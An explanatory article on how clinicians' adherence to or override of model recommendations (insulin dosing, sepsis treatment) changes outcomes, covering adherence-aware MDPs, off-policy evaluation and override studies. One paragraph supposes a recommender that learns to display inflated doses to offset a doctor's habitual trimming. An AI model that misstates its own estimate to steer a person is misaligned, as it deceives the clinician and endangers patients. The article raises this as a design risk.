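# How people's decisions to follow or override model recommendations shape outcomes in human-in-the-loop systems

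## What happens between a recommendation and an action

A human-in-the-loop system pairs a computer model with a person whose judgement affects what happens. In many of these systems, the model proposes an action and the person makes the final decision. For example, a hospital program suggests a dose and a doctor prescribes, or a risk score points towards detention and a judge rules on bail. The proposal is the *recommendation*, the person who receives it is the *decision-maker*, and the action someone carries out is the *implemented action*. An *override* is a decision that departs from the recommendation. *Adherence* is how often, or with what probability, the decision-maker implements the recommendation.

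Much of the research on medical models examines only the recommendation. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) surveyed the field and found mostly studies that learn a treatment rule from old records and then estimate how well the rule would have scored. But a patient responds to the dose a nurse injects, which may differ from the dose the model recommended.

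### One dose, from the screen to the record

In an invented case, a man with type 2 diabetes is in hospital because his blood glucose is too high. At seven in the morning it is 13 millimoles per litre, above the target range of 3.9 to 10. A model reads his chart and recommends 14 units of insulin before breakfast.

The number reaches the person through an *interface*, which includes everything between the model's output and the human choice, such as the screen, the wording, any explanation, the timing and the steps that an override requires. Two hospitals could use the same model with different interfaces. One might fill in "14 units" on the order form, so that accepting it takes a click but changing it requires a typed reason. The other might show the same number beside an empty box.

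Clinicians may then "accept, modify, delay, or ignore" the recommendation, as Zhao puts it. This doctor has just spoken to the man, who feels sick and does not want breakfast, so she orders 10 units. She could have ordered 14, waited for a second reading, or ignored the recommendation and written the order she had already planned. Delay is easy to overlook because 14 units at 7:00 and 14 units at 9:30 are different treatments, but they look the same in a database that keeps only the size of the dose.

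Zhao warns that the "action" in a health record may be an order rather than its delivery, and on a busy ward what is delivered can differ from what was ordered. In this case, the nurse injects 10 units at 7:40, and by late morning the man's glucose has fallen to 8.4.

The last step is recording what happened. A full record would include the 14 units recommended, what the screen showed, the 10 units ordered and injected, the times, the doctor's reason and the later reading. A sparse record might include only the recommended 14 units and the later reading of 8.4. Anyone who retrained the model on the sparse record would attribute to 14 units a result that 10 units produced. Trials can avoid this error by recording both adherence to the recommended doses and deviations from them, as Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) did in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*. Researchers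 must also decide how to use the deviations. Earlier work tended to treat a doctor's departure from the learned rule as the doctor's error, whereas *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes using clinicians' overrides to correct the model.

Even the full record doesn't show what dose the doctor would have chosen without seeing a recommendation. If she would have chosen 8 units, her order of 10 counts as an override even though the recommendation led her to raise the dose by 2. Researchers can measure this influence only if they record a decision before showing the recommendation. In the simulation study *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians prescribed fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) before seeing the AI's suggestion. They then changed their prescription in 105 of 228 trials (46%).

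### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for making a sequence of decisions. The system takes actions, receives scores for what follows, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the total score. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) defines the main terms plainly, and all of them apply to the ward.

The *state* describes the situation at a given moment, here the man's glucose readings, recent doses, and other illnesses. The *action* is what the system chooses, here a dose. The *reward* is a number that scores the result, high when glucose lands in the target range and low when it drops dangerously. A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to a set of probabilities over actions. The *time horizon* is how far ahead rewards count. With a horizon of one step, a large evening dose looks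 good if the bedtime reading is good, but a longer horizon also counts any glucose crash it causes at three in the morning.

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, combines these pieces and assumes that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the current action. The state therefore has to include anything from the past that still affects what happens next. For example, if last night's long-acting insulin is still working, the assumption fails unless the state includes it.

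The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, where later rewards count for less:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $t$ indexes the decision points, $r_t$ is the reward at point $t$, and $H$ is the horizon. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all chance outcomes under the policy. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. $H$ is often taken to be infinite, in which case $\gamma$ must be below 1 to keep the sum finite.

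*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a close real counterpart to the invented case, an insulin-dosing system built from the records of 12,981 inpatients in Shanghai. The system divides each day into seven periods, from before breakfast to bedtime. The action is an insulin dose from 1 to 40. The reward ranges from −1 to 1 and is −1 whenever glucose falls below 70 milligrams per decilitre (about 3.9 millimoles per litre). The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, so a reward one day (seven steps) ahead counts for $0.9^7$, a little under half as much as an immediate one.

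### Where the chosen action becomes the executed one

Two lines describe each step of an MDP:

$$a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)$$

On the left, the policy picks an action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. On the right, the world moves to its next state with probabilities $P$ that depend on $s_t$ and $a_t$. The standard model uses the same symbol on both sides, so it equates the chosen action with the executed one. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) follows this usual convention in saying that an agent "executes" its actions in an environment. The convention is harmless for a program that plays chess against itself, but it is wrong for the man on the ward, because $a_t$ is 14 on the left and 10 on the right.

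Wang and colleagues trained their insulin-dosing policy on the assumption that every recommended dose would be given. They first trained a patient model to simulate how glucose responds to insulin. The policy then proposed a dose, the patient model returned a new state and a reward as if the patient had received that dose, and the policy proposed the next one. The simulation did not include a doctor, although on the real ward a doctor could "adopt" or "reject" each recommendation.

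The omission matters less when adherence is high. In Wang and colleagues' trial with 16 patients, physicians adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. In the later randomised trial by Ying and colleagues, with 149 inpatients at three hospitals, they adopted 752 of 760 (98.9%). The standard model is nearly right at those rates. But both trials took place in specialist diabetes wards over about five days, under protocols that assigned patients to dosing by the system, so physicians had an unusually strong reason to follow its recommendations. Before the 16-patient trial, bedside endocrinologists had reviewed 40 of the system's plans, and even on a second review, after some weeks of working with it, they adopted only 77.5%. Adherence in ordinary practice could well be lower still.

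Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) note in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* that most algorithmic recommendations come from a calculation that assumes they will be implemented perfectly, and they propose a model that accounts for partial adherence. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), who work for a chronic care company, point out in *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* that a policy may issue "an alert the clinician will not act on", or recommend a medication change the clinic cannot deliver. A simulation built from past records may never reveal either failure.

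People can depart from a recommendation without disagreeing with it if they misjudge the situation and apply the right rule to the wrong state. Gopalakrishnan, Verma and Kambhampati (2021) argue in *Computing Policies That Account For The Effects Of Human Agent Uncertainty* that an optimal policy that people execute badly can do much worse than a policy that is suboptimal in theory but allows for their mistakes.

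We can keep the standard model by redefining the action as "show 14 units on the screen" instead of "inject 14 units". The chosen and executed actions are then the same again, and the doctor becomes part of the environment. The formulas don't change, but $P$, the probability of the next state, now depends on how tired the doctor is, what she thinks of the recommendation model after last week's mistake, and how the order form looks. For the Markov assumption to hold, the state would have to include all of that, and a patient's chart contains very little of it.

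### Acting alone, asking for approval, giving advice

Some systems don't allow people to override a recommendation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graded scales of automation back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for the remote control of undersea vehicles. This section needs to distinguish only three arrangements.

In the simplest arrangement, the system acts by itself. A closed-loop insulin pump reads a glucose sensor and continuously adjusts the flow of insulin without a doctor confirming each change. The five-level scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) calls a person an "observer" when they can only monitor the system and press an emergency off switch. Apart from mechanical faults, the standard model fits this arrangement well.

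Under approval, the system prepares an action and cannot proceed until a person agrees. A Utah pilot began this way with an AI agent, run by the company Doctronic, that renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. The agent is meant to act alone once doctors have checked its output for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), or for the first 250 renewals in each medication category, according to Fortune (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors were still checking after five months. The agent had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with those recommendations 91% of the time, though the figures come from the company's own physicians. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by four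 companies as of October, with Intermountain and University of Utah Health signed on.

When a model gives advice, the decision belongs to the person from the start. *Preliminary insights into artificial intelligence guided dosing in hypertension and diabetes* describes a pilot of the dosing system CURATE.AI that worked this way. At each clinic visit, the research team gave the physician a recommended dose, the physician chose the dose to prescribe, and the team recorded whether the two doses matched. A doctor in this position can choose a dose the model never proposed, and would still have to choose a dose if the model were switched off.

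That last fact is a better test than the button labels. The "adopt" and "reject" buttons in the Shanghai system look like approval, but a doctor who pressed "reject" still had a patient who needed insulin, and she had to set the dose herself. The kind of treatment is not a reliable test either, since the review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* covers trials of insulin systems that range from decision support to closed-loop control.

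From here on, the focus is advice. The two meanings of $a_t$ can differ most under this arrangement, and a claim about it needs testing.

### The claim to be tested

Gilbert and colleagues (2022, revised 2023) describe the Reward Report, a regularly updated document that records what a system optimises, how feedback reaches it and what its operators have learned. They expect these documents to be most useful where actions have "clear and automatic results". In their closing discussion, they extend the idea to clinical decision support, where the clinician decides how to implement the advice. They write that the interaction between person and computer there could "distort the interface between recommendations and human judgment" in ways that a pure reinforcement-learning view does not capture, but that deliberation over feedback from the system "could still elucidate unforeseen harms".

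Researchers can test whether a display distorts decisions by keeping the model's output fixed, varying the display, and seeing whether decisions change. Gilbert and colleagues cite one such result, that a doctor is more likely to defer to an incorrect recommendation when it comes with a paragraph of reasoning. But every display affects decisions somehow, and one that makes a doctor stop and think might improve her decision. Evidence of distortion therefore has to show that the display made decisions worse, as well as that it changed them.

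The part about deliberation is harder to test, and the paper gives no example of it in a system that advises a professional who then decides. Its worked examples are Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, the game-playing program MuZero, the film recommender MovieLens and the traffic-control project Flow. A convincing case would need an unforeseen harm that people discovered by discussing the system's feedback and that routine monitoring would have missed. It would also depend on what information the reviewers had. On the invented ward, a review group with only the thin record would see 14 units and a good glucose reading, and would not think to ask about the breakfast.

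## What a reinforcement-learning model misses when its advice can be declined

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that patients can lose far more than a tenth of a model's benefit when doctors decline one in ten of its recommendations. In their main example, 90% adherence produces a worse result than having no algorithm at all.

### Mixing two policies

Their model needs two policies and one number. The *baseline policy*, $\pi_{\text{base}}$, is what the decision-maker would do without advice. The recommended policy, $\pi_{\text{alg}}$, is what the algorithm proposes. The number $\theta$, between 0 and 1, is the adherence level. At each decision the person follows the recommendation with probability $\theta$ and otherwise goes back to usual practice, which gives the effective policy:

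$$\pi_{\text{eff}}=\theta\,\pi_{\text{alg}}+(1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}$$

On the invented ward, suppose the model recommends 14 units of insulin, the doctor would normally give 8, and $\theta$ is 0.9. The patient then gets 14 units with probability 0.9 and 8 units with probability 0.1.

A standard reinforcement-learning model chooses $\pi_{\text{alg}}$ to maximize $J(\pi_{\text{alg}})$, while an *adherence-aware* MDP chooses it to maximize $J(\pi_{\text{eff}})$, which also depends on the person's habits.

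Both searches give the same answer when no decision affects a later one. For example, if each patient needs only one decision, and it doesn't affect the next patient, the best action is also the best advice, however often people decline it. The answers can differ when one decision affects the next. A doctor might accept advice to start an unfamiliar drug and then, at the next decision, fall back on a habit that suits the old drug.

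### The five-state example

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's example has five states and two decisions. Everyone starts in State 1 and moves to State 2 or 3, then to State 4 or 5, where they stay permanently. State 2 gives a reward of 0.1 once, State 4 gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other states give no reward. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.5, reaching State 4 at the second step is worth $0.25+0.125+\dots=0.5$, and passing through State 2 on the way adds 0.05.

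The usual policy goes from State 1 to State 3 to State 4 and returns 0.50. The recommended policy goes through State 2 instead of State 3 and returns 0.55 if the person follows it fully. Each policy contains a bad instruction for a state it never visits. The usual policy would go from State 2 to State 5, and the recommended policy would go from State 3 to State 5. The authors suggest that in medicine, State 2 could be a new treatment that the practitioner is not used to prescribing.

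A person who follows the advice only some of the time can take any of four routes:

| Route | What the person does | Probability | Share at $\theta=0.9$ | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 → 4 | Follows both times | $\theta^2$ | 81% | 0.55 |
| 1 → 2 → 5 | Follows, then declines | $\theta(1-\theta)$ | 9% | 0.05 |
| 1 → 3 → 5 | Declines, then follows | $(1-\theta)\theta$ | 9% | 0 |
| 1 → 3 → 4 | Declines both times | $(1-\theta)^2$ | 1% | 0.50 |

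Multiplying each return by its probability and adding up gives

$$J(\pi_{\text{eff}})=0.5+\theta(\theta-0.95).$$

At 90% adherence, the result is 0.455, below the 0.50 that people would get with no algorithm. The result is worst near 47.5% adherence, at about 0.27. Following the recommended policy is better than using no algorithm only when adherence is above 95%.

### Two thresholds, 0.95 and 0.90

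Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also give a formula for the adherence level at which the best advice changes, $1-0.1(1-\gamma)/\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.5$ it gives 0.90. The 0.95 above is also correct, but it applies to a different policy.

We can find the best advice by working backwards. State 4 is worth $1/(1-0.5)=2$ to someone already there, and State 5 is worth 0. From State 3, the best advice and the usual habit both lead to State 4, so State 3 is worth $0.5\times 2=1$. From State 2, the best advice is also State 4, but the person takes it only with probability $\theta$, so State 2 is worth $0.1+\theta\times 0.5\times 2=0.1+\theta$. Sending someone to State 2 is therefore worthwhile only if $0.1+\theta>1$, or $\theta>0.90$.

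This calculation sends people from State 3 to State 4, whereas the policy in the table sends them to State 5. The mistake has no effect with full adherence, because nobody reaches State 3, but it lowers the return considerably with partial adherence. Correcting it changes the return to $0.5+0.5\,\theta(\theta-0.9)$, which is exactly 0.50 at 90% adherence. The whole shortfall of 0.045 in the headline result therefore comes from a bad instruction for a state that the algorithm treated as unreachable. Standard methods that compute the best action in every state would not give that instruction.

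The problem remains after the correction. At 80% adherence, the corrected policy returns 0.46, which is still worse than using no algorithm. Below 90% adherence, the best the algorithm can do is recommend what the person already does, even though the route through States 2 and 4 is the best course of action. This is what Grand-Clément and Pauphilet mean by their title, *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*.

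The average return depends on the pattern of refusals as well as their number. The table assumes that people decide afresh at each step whether to follow, which gives a return of 0.455 at 90% adherence. If instead nine doctors in ten always follow and the tenth never does, overall adherence is still 90%, but nobody mixes the two policies, and the average return is $0.9\times0.55+0.1\times0.50=0.545$. Wang and colleagues' 16-patient insulin trial had a 90.2% adoption rate, but we can't tell from that rate alone which case is closer to the trial.

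### When partial adherence helps, and how much it can hurt

If State 5 gives a reward of 2 at every step instead of 0, the instructions that were mistakes become good ones, because the person's own choice is right in State 2 and the algorithm's is right in State 3. The return is $0.5+\theta(1.05-\theta)$, or 0.775 at 50% adherence, well above what either policy achieves alone.

I would not rely much on this example as a model of teamwork. The mixture beats both policies only because both are poor. Going from State 2 to State 5 every time would return 1.05, and Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out that a mixture can never beat both policies if one of them is optimal. The person in this model also doesn't know when to decline the advice, and benefits by luck.

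They prove that the loss has no upper limit. For any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1 and any number $M$, there is an MDP in which an algorithm that assumes full adherence does worse than usual practice by at least $M$. The proof uses the same five states, with the reward in State 5 back at 0, and moves the discount factor towards 1 so that the permanent rewards dominate. At $\gamma=0.99$, the usual policy returns about 98. Full adherence would increase this by 0.1, but 90% adherence reduces it by 17.6, or by 8.7 if the State 3 instruction is corrected.

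The loss can grow without limit in units of reward, but as a share of the usual return it approaches $2\theta(1-\theta)$ in this example, which is 18% at 90% adherence and never more than half. The theorem doesn't show how common such cases are.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's simulations give a better sense of ordinary cases. In a simplified healthcare model with five levels of illness and death, the decision-maker chooses a low, medium or high dose. With full adherence, the best policy gives a low dose in the two healthiest states and a high dose in the other three. They then measured how much of the best achievable return is lost by recommending that policy when adherence is only partial:

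| Usual practice | Adherence above which the full-adherence policy is still the best advice | Largest loss at any adherence level |
|---|---|---|
| Always a low dose | 82% | 6.52% |
| Always a medium dose | 51% | 0.97% |
| Always a high dose | 20% | Close to 0% |

Two hospitals could therefore use the same software and follow its advice equally often, yet need different advice, because their doctors do different things when they decline it. In a second simulation, about when to repair a machine, the largest loss was 13.34% when operators' usual practice was never to repair, and 4.01% when they repaired only in the worst states.

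### Computing advice that allows for refusals

Finding the best advice for a known $\theta$ is no harder than solving an ordinary MDP. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet replace the probabilities of the next state with

$$P'(s'\mid s,a)=\theta\,P(s'\mid s,a)+(1-\theta)\sum_{a'}\pi_{\text{base}}(a'\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a'),$$

and average the rewards in the same way. Here $a$ is the recommendation, $s$ the current state and $s'$ the next one. Standard software can then solve the new problem. Because recommending the usual policy is always an option, the resulting advice can never do worse than usual practice, provided the model is right.

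If nobody knows $\theta$ exactly, a lower bound on it is enough to choose the recommendations with the best worst-case outcome. In the five-state example, if adherence could lie anywhere between 85% and 99%, the cautious choice is to recommend usual practice. But if adherence turns out to be 99%, people get 0.50 under that choice instead of about 0.545.

The calculation still needs the probabilities $P$. Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023), in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, propose a method that learns from experience instead. Ordinary *Q-learning* keeps a table of values $Q(s,a)$, each an estimate of the total reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step it moves the relevant entry towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Their version allows for the chance that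 the person won't take the best next action:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big\{r+\gamma\big[\hat\theta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')+(1-\hat\theta)\,Q(s',\pi_{\text{base}}(s'))\big]-Q(s,a)\Big\}$$

The step size $\alpha$ controls how far the entry moves. $\hat\theta$ is a running estimate of adherence, the share of past decisions in which the person followed the algorithm's recommendation. Faros and colleagues prove that the values converge to the optimum and demonstrate the method on an inventory problem.

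A hospital would struggle to meet the conditions of the convergence proof. Adherence has to stay constant, and the algorithm has to know the baseline policy in advance. That policy must choose a single action in each state. The algorithm also has to try every action in every state repeatedly, which is acceptable when setting stock levels but not when dosing insulin.

Even measuring adherence is hard, because when the recommendation matches what the doctor would have done anyway, her action doesn't show whether she followed it. Suppose the recommended dose equals her usual dose in 60 of 100 cases, and she accepts 20 of the other 40. Her doses match the recommendations 80% of the time, but she followed only half of the recommendations that differed from her usual dose. The adherence rate in the mixture formula should be the second figure, 50%.

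### Is the person just part of the environment?

A reinforcement-learning researcher might reply that this needs no new theory, because we can redefine the action as "show 14 units" and treat the doctor as part of the environment, as in the previous section.

The reply is mathematically correct, and the formula for $P'$ above is an example, since it includes the person's behaviour in the probabilities of the next state. But the reply leaves open how to obtain $P'$. Old hospital records show how patients responded to the doses doctors gave, but not how doctors responded to a recommendation system that did not yet exist. Before deployment, somebody has to assume how doctors will respond, and full compliance is one such assumption.

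After deployment, the system could learn $P'$ directly by showing recommendations and observing what follows. But the way people respond to recommendations can change. If a doctor loses confidence in the system, an algorithm that has learned only the combined effect of the doctor's decisions and the patient's response must relearn that effect, even though insulin works as it did before. A model that separates the two can keep its estimate of insulin's effect and update $\theta$.

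Some researchers include the person's changing attitude in the model's state. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) models patients who receive treatment recommendations through an app. Each patient's engagement depends partly on past adherence and affects the probability that they follow the next recommendation. The platform observes whether they followed it and learns the unknown parameters. *An Adaptive Control Approach to Treatment Selection for Substance Use Disorders* (2025) assumes, more realistically, that engagement is only partly observable. Its algorithms estimate each patient's parameters from behaviour and then choose how burdensome a treatment to offer, though the tests used synthetic patients.

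Both models describe patients, and a clinician who advises hundreds of people would have to be modelled differently. Still, they show that treating the human as part of the environment can account for adherence that changes over time, if the modeller knows what drives the change and can measure some trace of it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, however, conjecture that letting $\theta$ respond to the advice at each step would make complex problems of this kind intractable, and they warn that a model built on the wrong reason for refusals could mislead.

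Treating the doctor as part of the environment can also lead a system to recommend a dose other than the one it estimates is best for the patient. If a doctor habitually trims every suggestion by 4 units, a system rewarded only according to the final dose will learn to show 18 when it estimates that 14 is best. A colleague who follows that recommendation exactly will give an overdose, and the first doctor may trim more once she notices that the suggestions are inflated. Designers who model the doctor this way should probably also require every recommendation to be safe if followed exactly.

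### What a single adherence number leaves out

The mixture formula doesn't explain why people decline. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet see this as a strength because the formula can then cover many causes. Their theorems partly support this view by showing that the same advice is optimal whether people decline at random, independently at each step, or an adversary chooses the worst moments to decline while keeping adherence at or above $\theta$ everywhere. But several things that happen on a real ward don't fit the formula.

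The formula assumes that a doctor who declines the advice does what she would have done without it. If the doctor on the invented ward would have given 8 units but gives 10 after seeing a recommendation of 14, the formula fails, because a mixture of "always 14" and "always 8" never produces a 10. Here the advice affects what she does when she declines as well as how likely she is to accept.

The display also affects $\theta$. A hospital that fills in the recommended dose on the order form will probably have higher adherence than one that shows it beside an empty box, so $\theta$ describes the model and the interface together. An estimate from one hospital may not apply to another, or to the same hospital after a software update. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet allow $\theta$ to vary with the patient's condition, and to be higher when a recommendation is close to usual practice. Either extension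 could include the interface, but someone would have to measure adherence under each design.

Errors can quickly change the adherence rate $\theta$. In the corrected five-state example, the recommended policy returns about 0.52 at 95% adherence. If one bad recommendation makes people wary and adherence drops to 80%, the return falls to 0.46, and the same algorithm's advice becomes harmful instead of helpful.

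Facts that the model can't see are the most serious omission, in my view, because they can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the man on the ward skips breakfast one morning in ten, and the model doesn't know which. Give the possible results these invented scores:

| Dose | He eats | He skips breakfast | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 units | 1 | −4 | 0.50 |
| 8 units | 0.5 | 1 | 0.55 |

A doctor who declines the 14 units on a random tenth of mornings averages 0.505, as the mixture formula predicts, while a doctor who declines exactly when the patient isn't eating averages 1 with the same 90% adherence. An adherence-aware algorithm would compare 0.50 with 0.55 and recommend 8 units every morning, which loses nearly half of what the second doctor achieved with the old advice.

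In this example, persuading the informed doctor to accept every recommendation of 14 units would cut the average from 1 to 0.50. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that higher adherence never lowers the return if the advice adapts to $\theta$, and they conclude that it is always worth trying to raise adherence. Their result holds when the model describes the problem correctly and refusals carry no extra information, but the informed doctor's refusals do carry extra information.

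### Judging a new policy from old records

Researchers can rarely let an untested policy treat patients, so they use records of what doctors did to estimate how well it would have done. This is called *off-policy evaluation* because the data came from a different policy than the one being evaluated.

One method, importance sampling, reweights the records. Patients who happened to receive what the new policy would have recommended count for more, and the others count for less or not at all:

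$$\hat J(\pi_{\text{alg}})=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\prod_t\frac{\pi_{\text{alg}}(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}\right]G_i$$

$G_i$ is the total discounted reward for patient $i$, and the product is the patient's weight. If doctors gave 14 units to one in five similar patients, and the new policy always recommends 14, each patient who got 14 units has a weight of five and the others have a weight of zero. The weights for successive decisions are multiplied together. If the doctors' dose matches the new policy half the time, independently, at each of seven decisions in a day, only one record in 128 matches all day, and it gets a weight of 128. The result can then depend mostly on a few unusual patients.

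Another approach is to build a model of how patients respond and run the new policy in it, as the Shanghai team did with insulin. This gives steadier estimates, but any error in the patient model carries over into them. "Doubly robust" methods combine the two approaches. Zhao recommends reporting estimates from at least two families of method, but warns that agreement between them doesn't show that their shared assumptions are true. All these methods need enough records of the actions in question, and the records must include whatever influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. If doctors gave less insulin to patients who weren't eating, and nobody wrote that down, the estimates for the smaller dose will be wrong.

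Even with perfect and unlimited records, off-policy evaluation of the recommended policy in the five-state example would give 0.55, the correct value if everyone followed the policy. At 90% adherence, the real result would be 0.455. More data can't close this gap, because the evaluation estimates the result under full adherence.

Researchers could evaluate the effective policy instead. This is somewhat easier statistically, because the effective policy includes some usual practice and is therefore closer to the old records. With $\theta=0.9$, the patients in the earlier example who received 14 units would count 4.6 times instead of five, and the others would count 0.1 times instead of not at all. But researchers would still need a value for $\theta$ before any doctor had seen a recommendation.

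They would also need to know what doctors do in situations that the new advice creates. In the five-state example, people following usual practice never enter State 2, so the old records contain no evidence of the harmful habit of going from State 2 to State 5. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet can handle an uncertain baseline by planning for the worst case in a plausible range, but for State 2 that range would have to come from asking doctors or observing them in a trial.

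### The AI Clinician and sepsis

The best-known system of this kind recommends treatment for sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described it in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, but there is little agreement on the best doses.

The system's design closely follows the standard model. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Komorowski and colleagues trained it on 17,083 intensive-care patients from Boston. They divided each stay into four-hour blocks, sorted the patient's condition in each block into one of 750 states, and had the system suggest a dose of fluid and of vasopressor. The reward depends on whether the patient was alive after 90 days, and the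 return runs from −100 to +100. They then computed the policy with the highest expected return, without accounting for the possibility that a doctor might decline the system's advice.

Using records, Komorowski and colleagues found that the estimated value of the system's choices was, on average, reliably higher than that of the clinicians' choices. They also found that, in a separate group of patients, mortality was lowest where clinicians gave the doses the system would have chosen.

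The second finding is weaker than it sounds. None of these patients' doctors had seen a recommendation, so any match was a coincidence. Doctors may depart furthest from typical doses when a patient is deteriorating, and such patients are more likely to die whatever the dose. The comparison could therefore reflect the severity of the patients' illness as much as the quality of the doses.

The first finding depends on off-policy evaluation, which can produce implausible estimates. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) later estimated the value of the original policy at 99.5 and of the clinicians' policy at 0. If the original scale applies, 99.5 is almost the highest possible score and would mean that nearly every patient survived. I find it much easier to believe that the estimate is wrong than that better doses of two treatments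 could achieve this.

Festor and colleagues also checked the system against four hazards that experts had defined, such as leaving a patient with very low blood pressure without vasopressors and with little or no fluid. Clinicians had made one of the four hazardous choices at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points. The original system would have recommended one at 20,079, and a version retrained with penalties for these choices at 18,929. These figures are useful for judging the recommendations, but the number of hazards avoided would depend on whether doctors accepted the safer advice in those particular cases. Festor and colleagues also acknowledge that clinicians may have had reasons that the data don't contain. For example, some may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well.

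In *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) trained models on hourly data from 33,779 patients to predict changes in the severity of sepsis 6, 12 and 18 hours ahead. Including the doses patients received barely improved the predictions, and shuffling those doses among patients barely worsened them. Either the differences between doctors' doses were too small to have a visible effect, or the models failed to learn that effect, and Park and colleagues can't rule out the second explanation. If the first is right, the records contain very little information for choosing between doses.

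Their paper also relays a criticism by Jeter and colleagues that explains how such a system could recommend something dangerous. Common treatments have poor average results in the sickest patients because many of them die, but a rare treatment may look excellent because a handful of patients happened to survive it. An algorithm searching for the highest estimated value will tend to pick the rare treatment.

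Newer sepsis policies have similar support. Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, report a policy that scores higher than clinicians on three off-policy estimators. The margins are modest, at 9.18 against 8.60, 18.42 against 17.76 and 17.80 against 17.50, and the policy's estimated value varies widely between estimators. Purwanti and colleagues call for further validation in prospective or simulation-based settings.

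### Looking for prospective results

A prospective study follows patients forward from when doctors start receiving the advice. In the six-step "evidence ladder" in Zhao's 2026 review, off-policy evaluation belongs to the third step, estimation, and a prospective study is the fifth, between stress testing and monitoring in routine use. Zhao writes that a prospective study evaluates a "joint human–AI policy", and that off-policy evaluation "does not measure usability, adherence, workflow adaptation, or equilibrium effects". Zhao also calls prospective evaluations scarce.

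Some studies that count as prospective don't test the joint policy either. In a silent trial, the system runs on live patients' data but nobody sees its output. This can show whether the software works on current data, but not whether people would follow or decline its advice.

There is more prospective evidence on sepsis alerts than on sepsis treatment policies. The 2025 review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of TREWS, a system that warns doctors about patients who may have sepsis, covering more than 590,000 patient encounters. When clinicians acted on an alert within three hours, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they left the alert unaddressed. The review presents this as evidence that the alerts can improve outcomes, but clinicians chose which alerts to act on. Doctors may respond faster when the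 signs of sepsis are clear and treatment is straightforward, or when the ward is well staffed, and either could affect survival.

Headlines can hide this distinction. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality* covers OVISS, a study that used reinforcement learning on patient records to find a rule for when to start the drug vasopressin. "Reduced" suggests that doctors tried the rule and fewer patients died, but the article notes that no randomised trial has identified an ideal strategy for starting the drug.

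A sounder design randomly assigns patients, doctors or wards to receive advice or not, and compares everyone in the two groups, including cases in which doctors declined the advice. The difference reflects the effective policy under that trial's interface and level of adherence. Ying and colleagues' randomised insulin trial, a later and larger study than Wang and colleagues', gave recommendations to real physicians, unlike the studies of sepsis policies above. But those physicians almost never declined, so the trial provides very little evidence about a ward where doctors decline one recommendation in five.

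## Why people follow or override a recommendation

The doctor on the invented ward could have several reasons for ordering 10 units of insulin instead of the recommended 14. She may know that the man isn't eating, or she may worry more about low blood glucose than the designers did when they set the reward. She may no longer trust the model because it made a bad mistake last week. Or she may expect colleagues to blame her if she accepts the dose and the patient collapses. Adherence falls by the same amount in each case, but the right response depends on her reason. The hospital could start recording meals, change the reward, show her how often the model has been right, or change how it investigates accidents. A log of overrides seldom shows the reason, so the most useful studies are those in which one cause varies and the others stay roughly the same.

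### Knowing something the model doesn't

Kesavan and Kushwaha studied a retailer of replacement car parts whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. Their paper, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), starts from the usual argument for allowing overrides, which is that managers may have private information. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet report that merchants overrode 71.24% of the tool's recommendations and that profitability fell by 5.77%.

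Merchants' overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. This fits the private-information explanation, because the tool has little sales history for a new product, while a merchant may have heard from customers that demand is rising. The tool has a long sales history for an old product, and the merchant has less to add.

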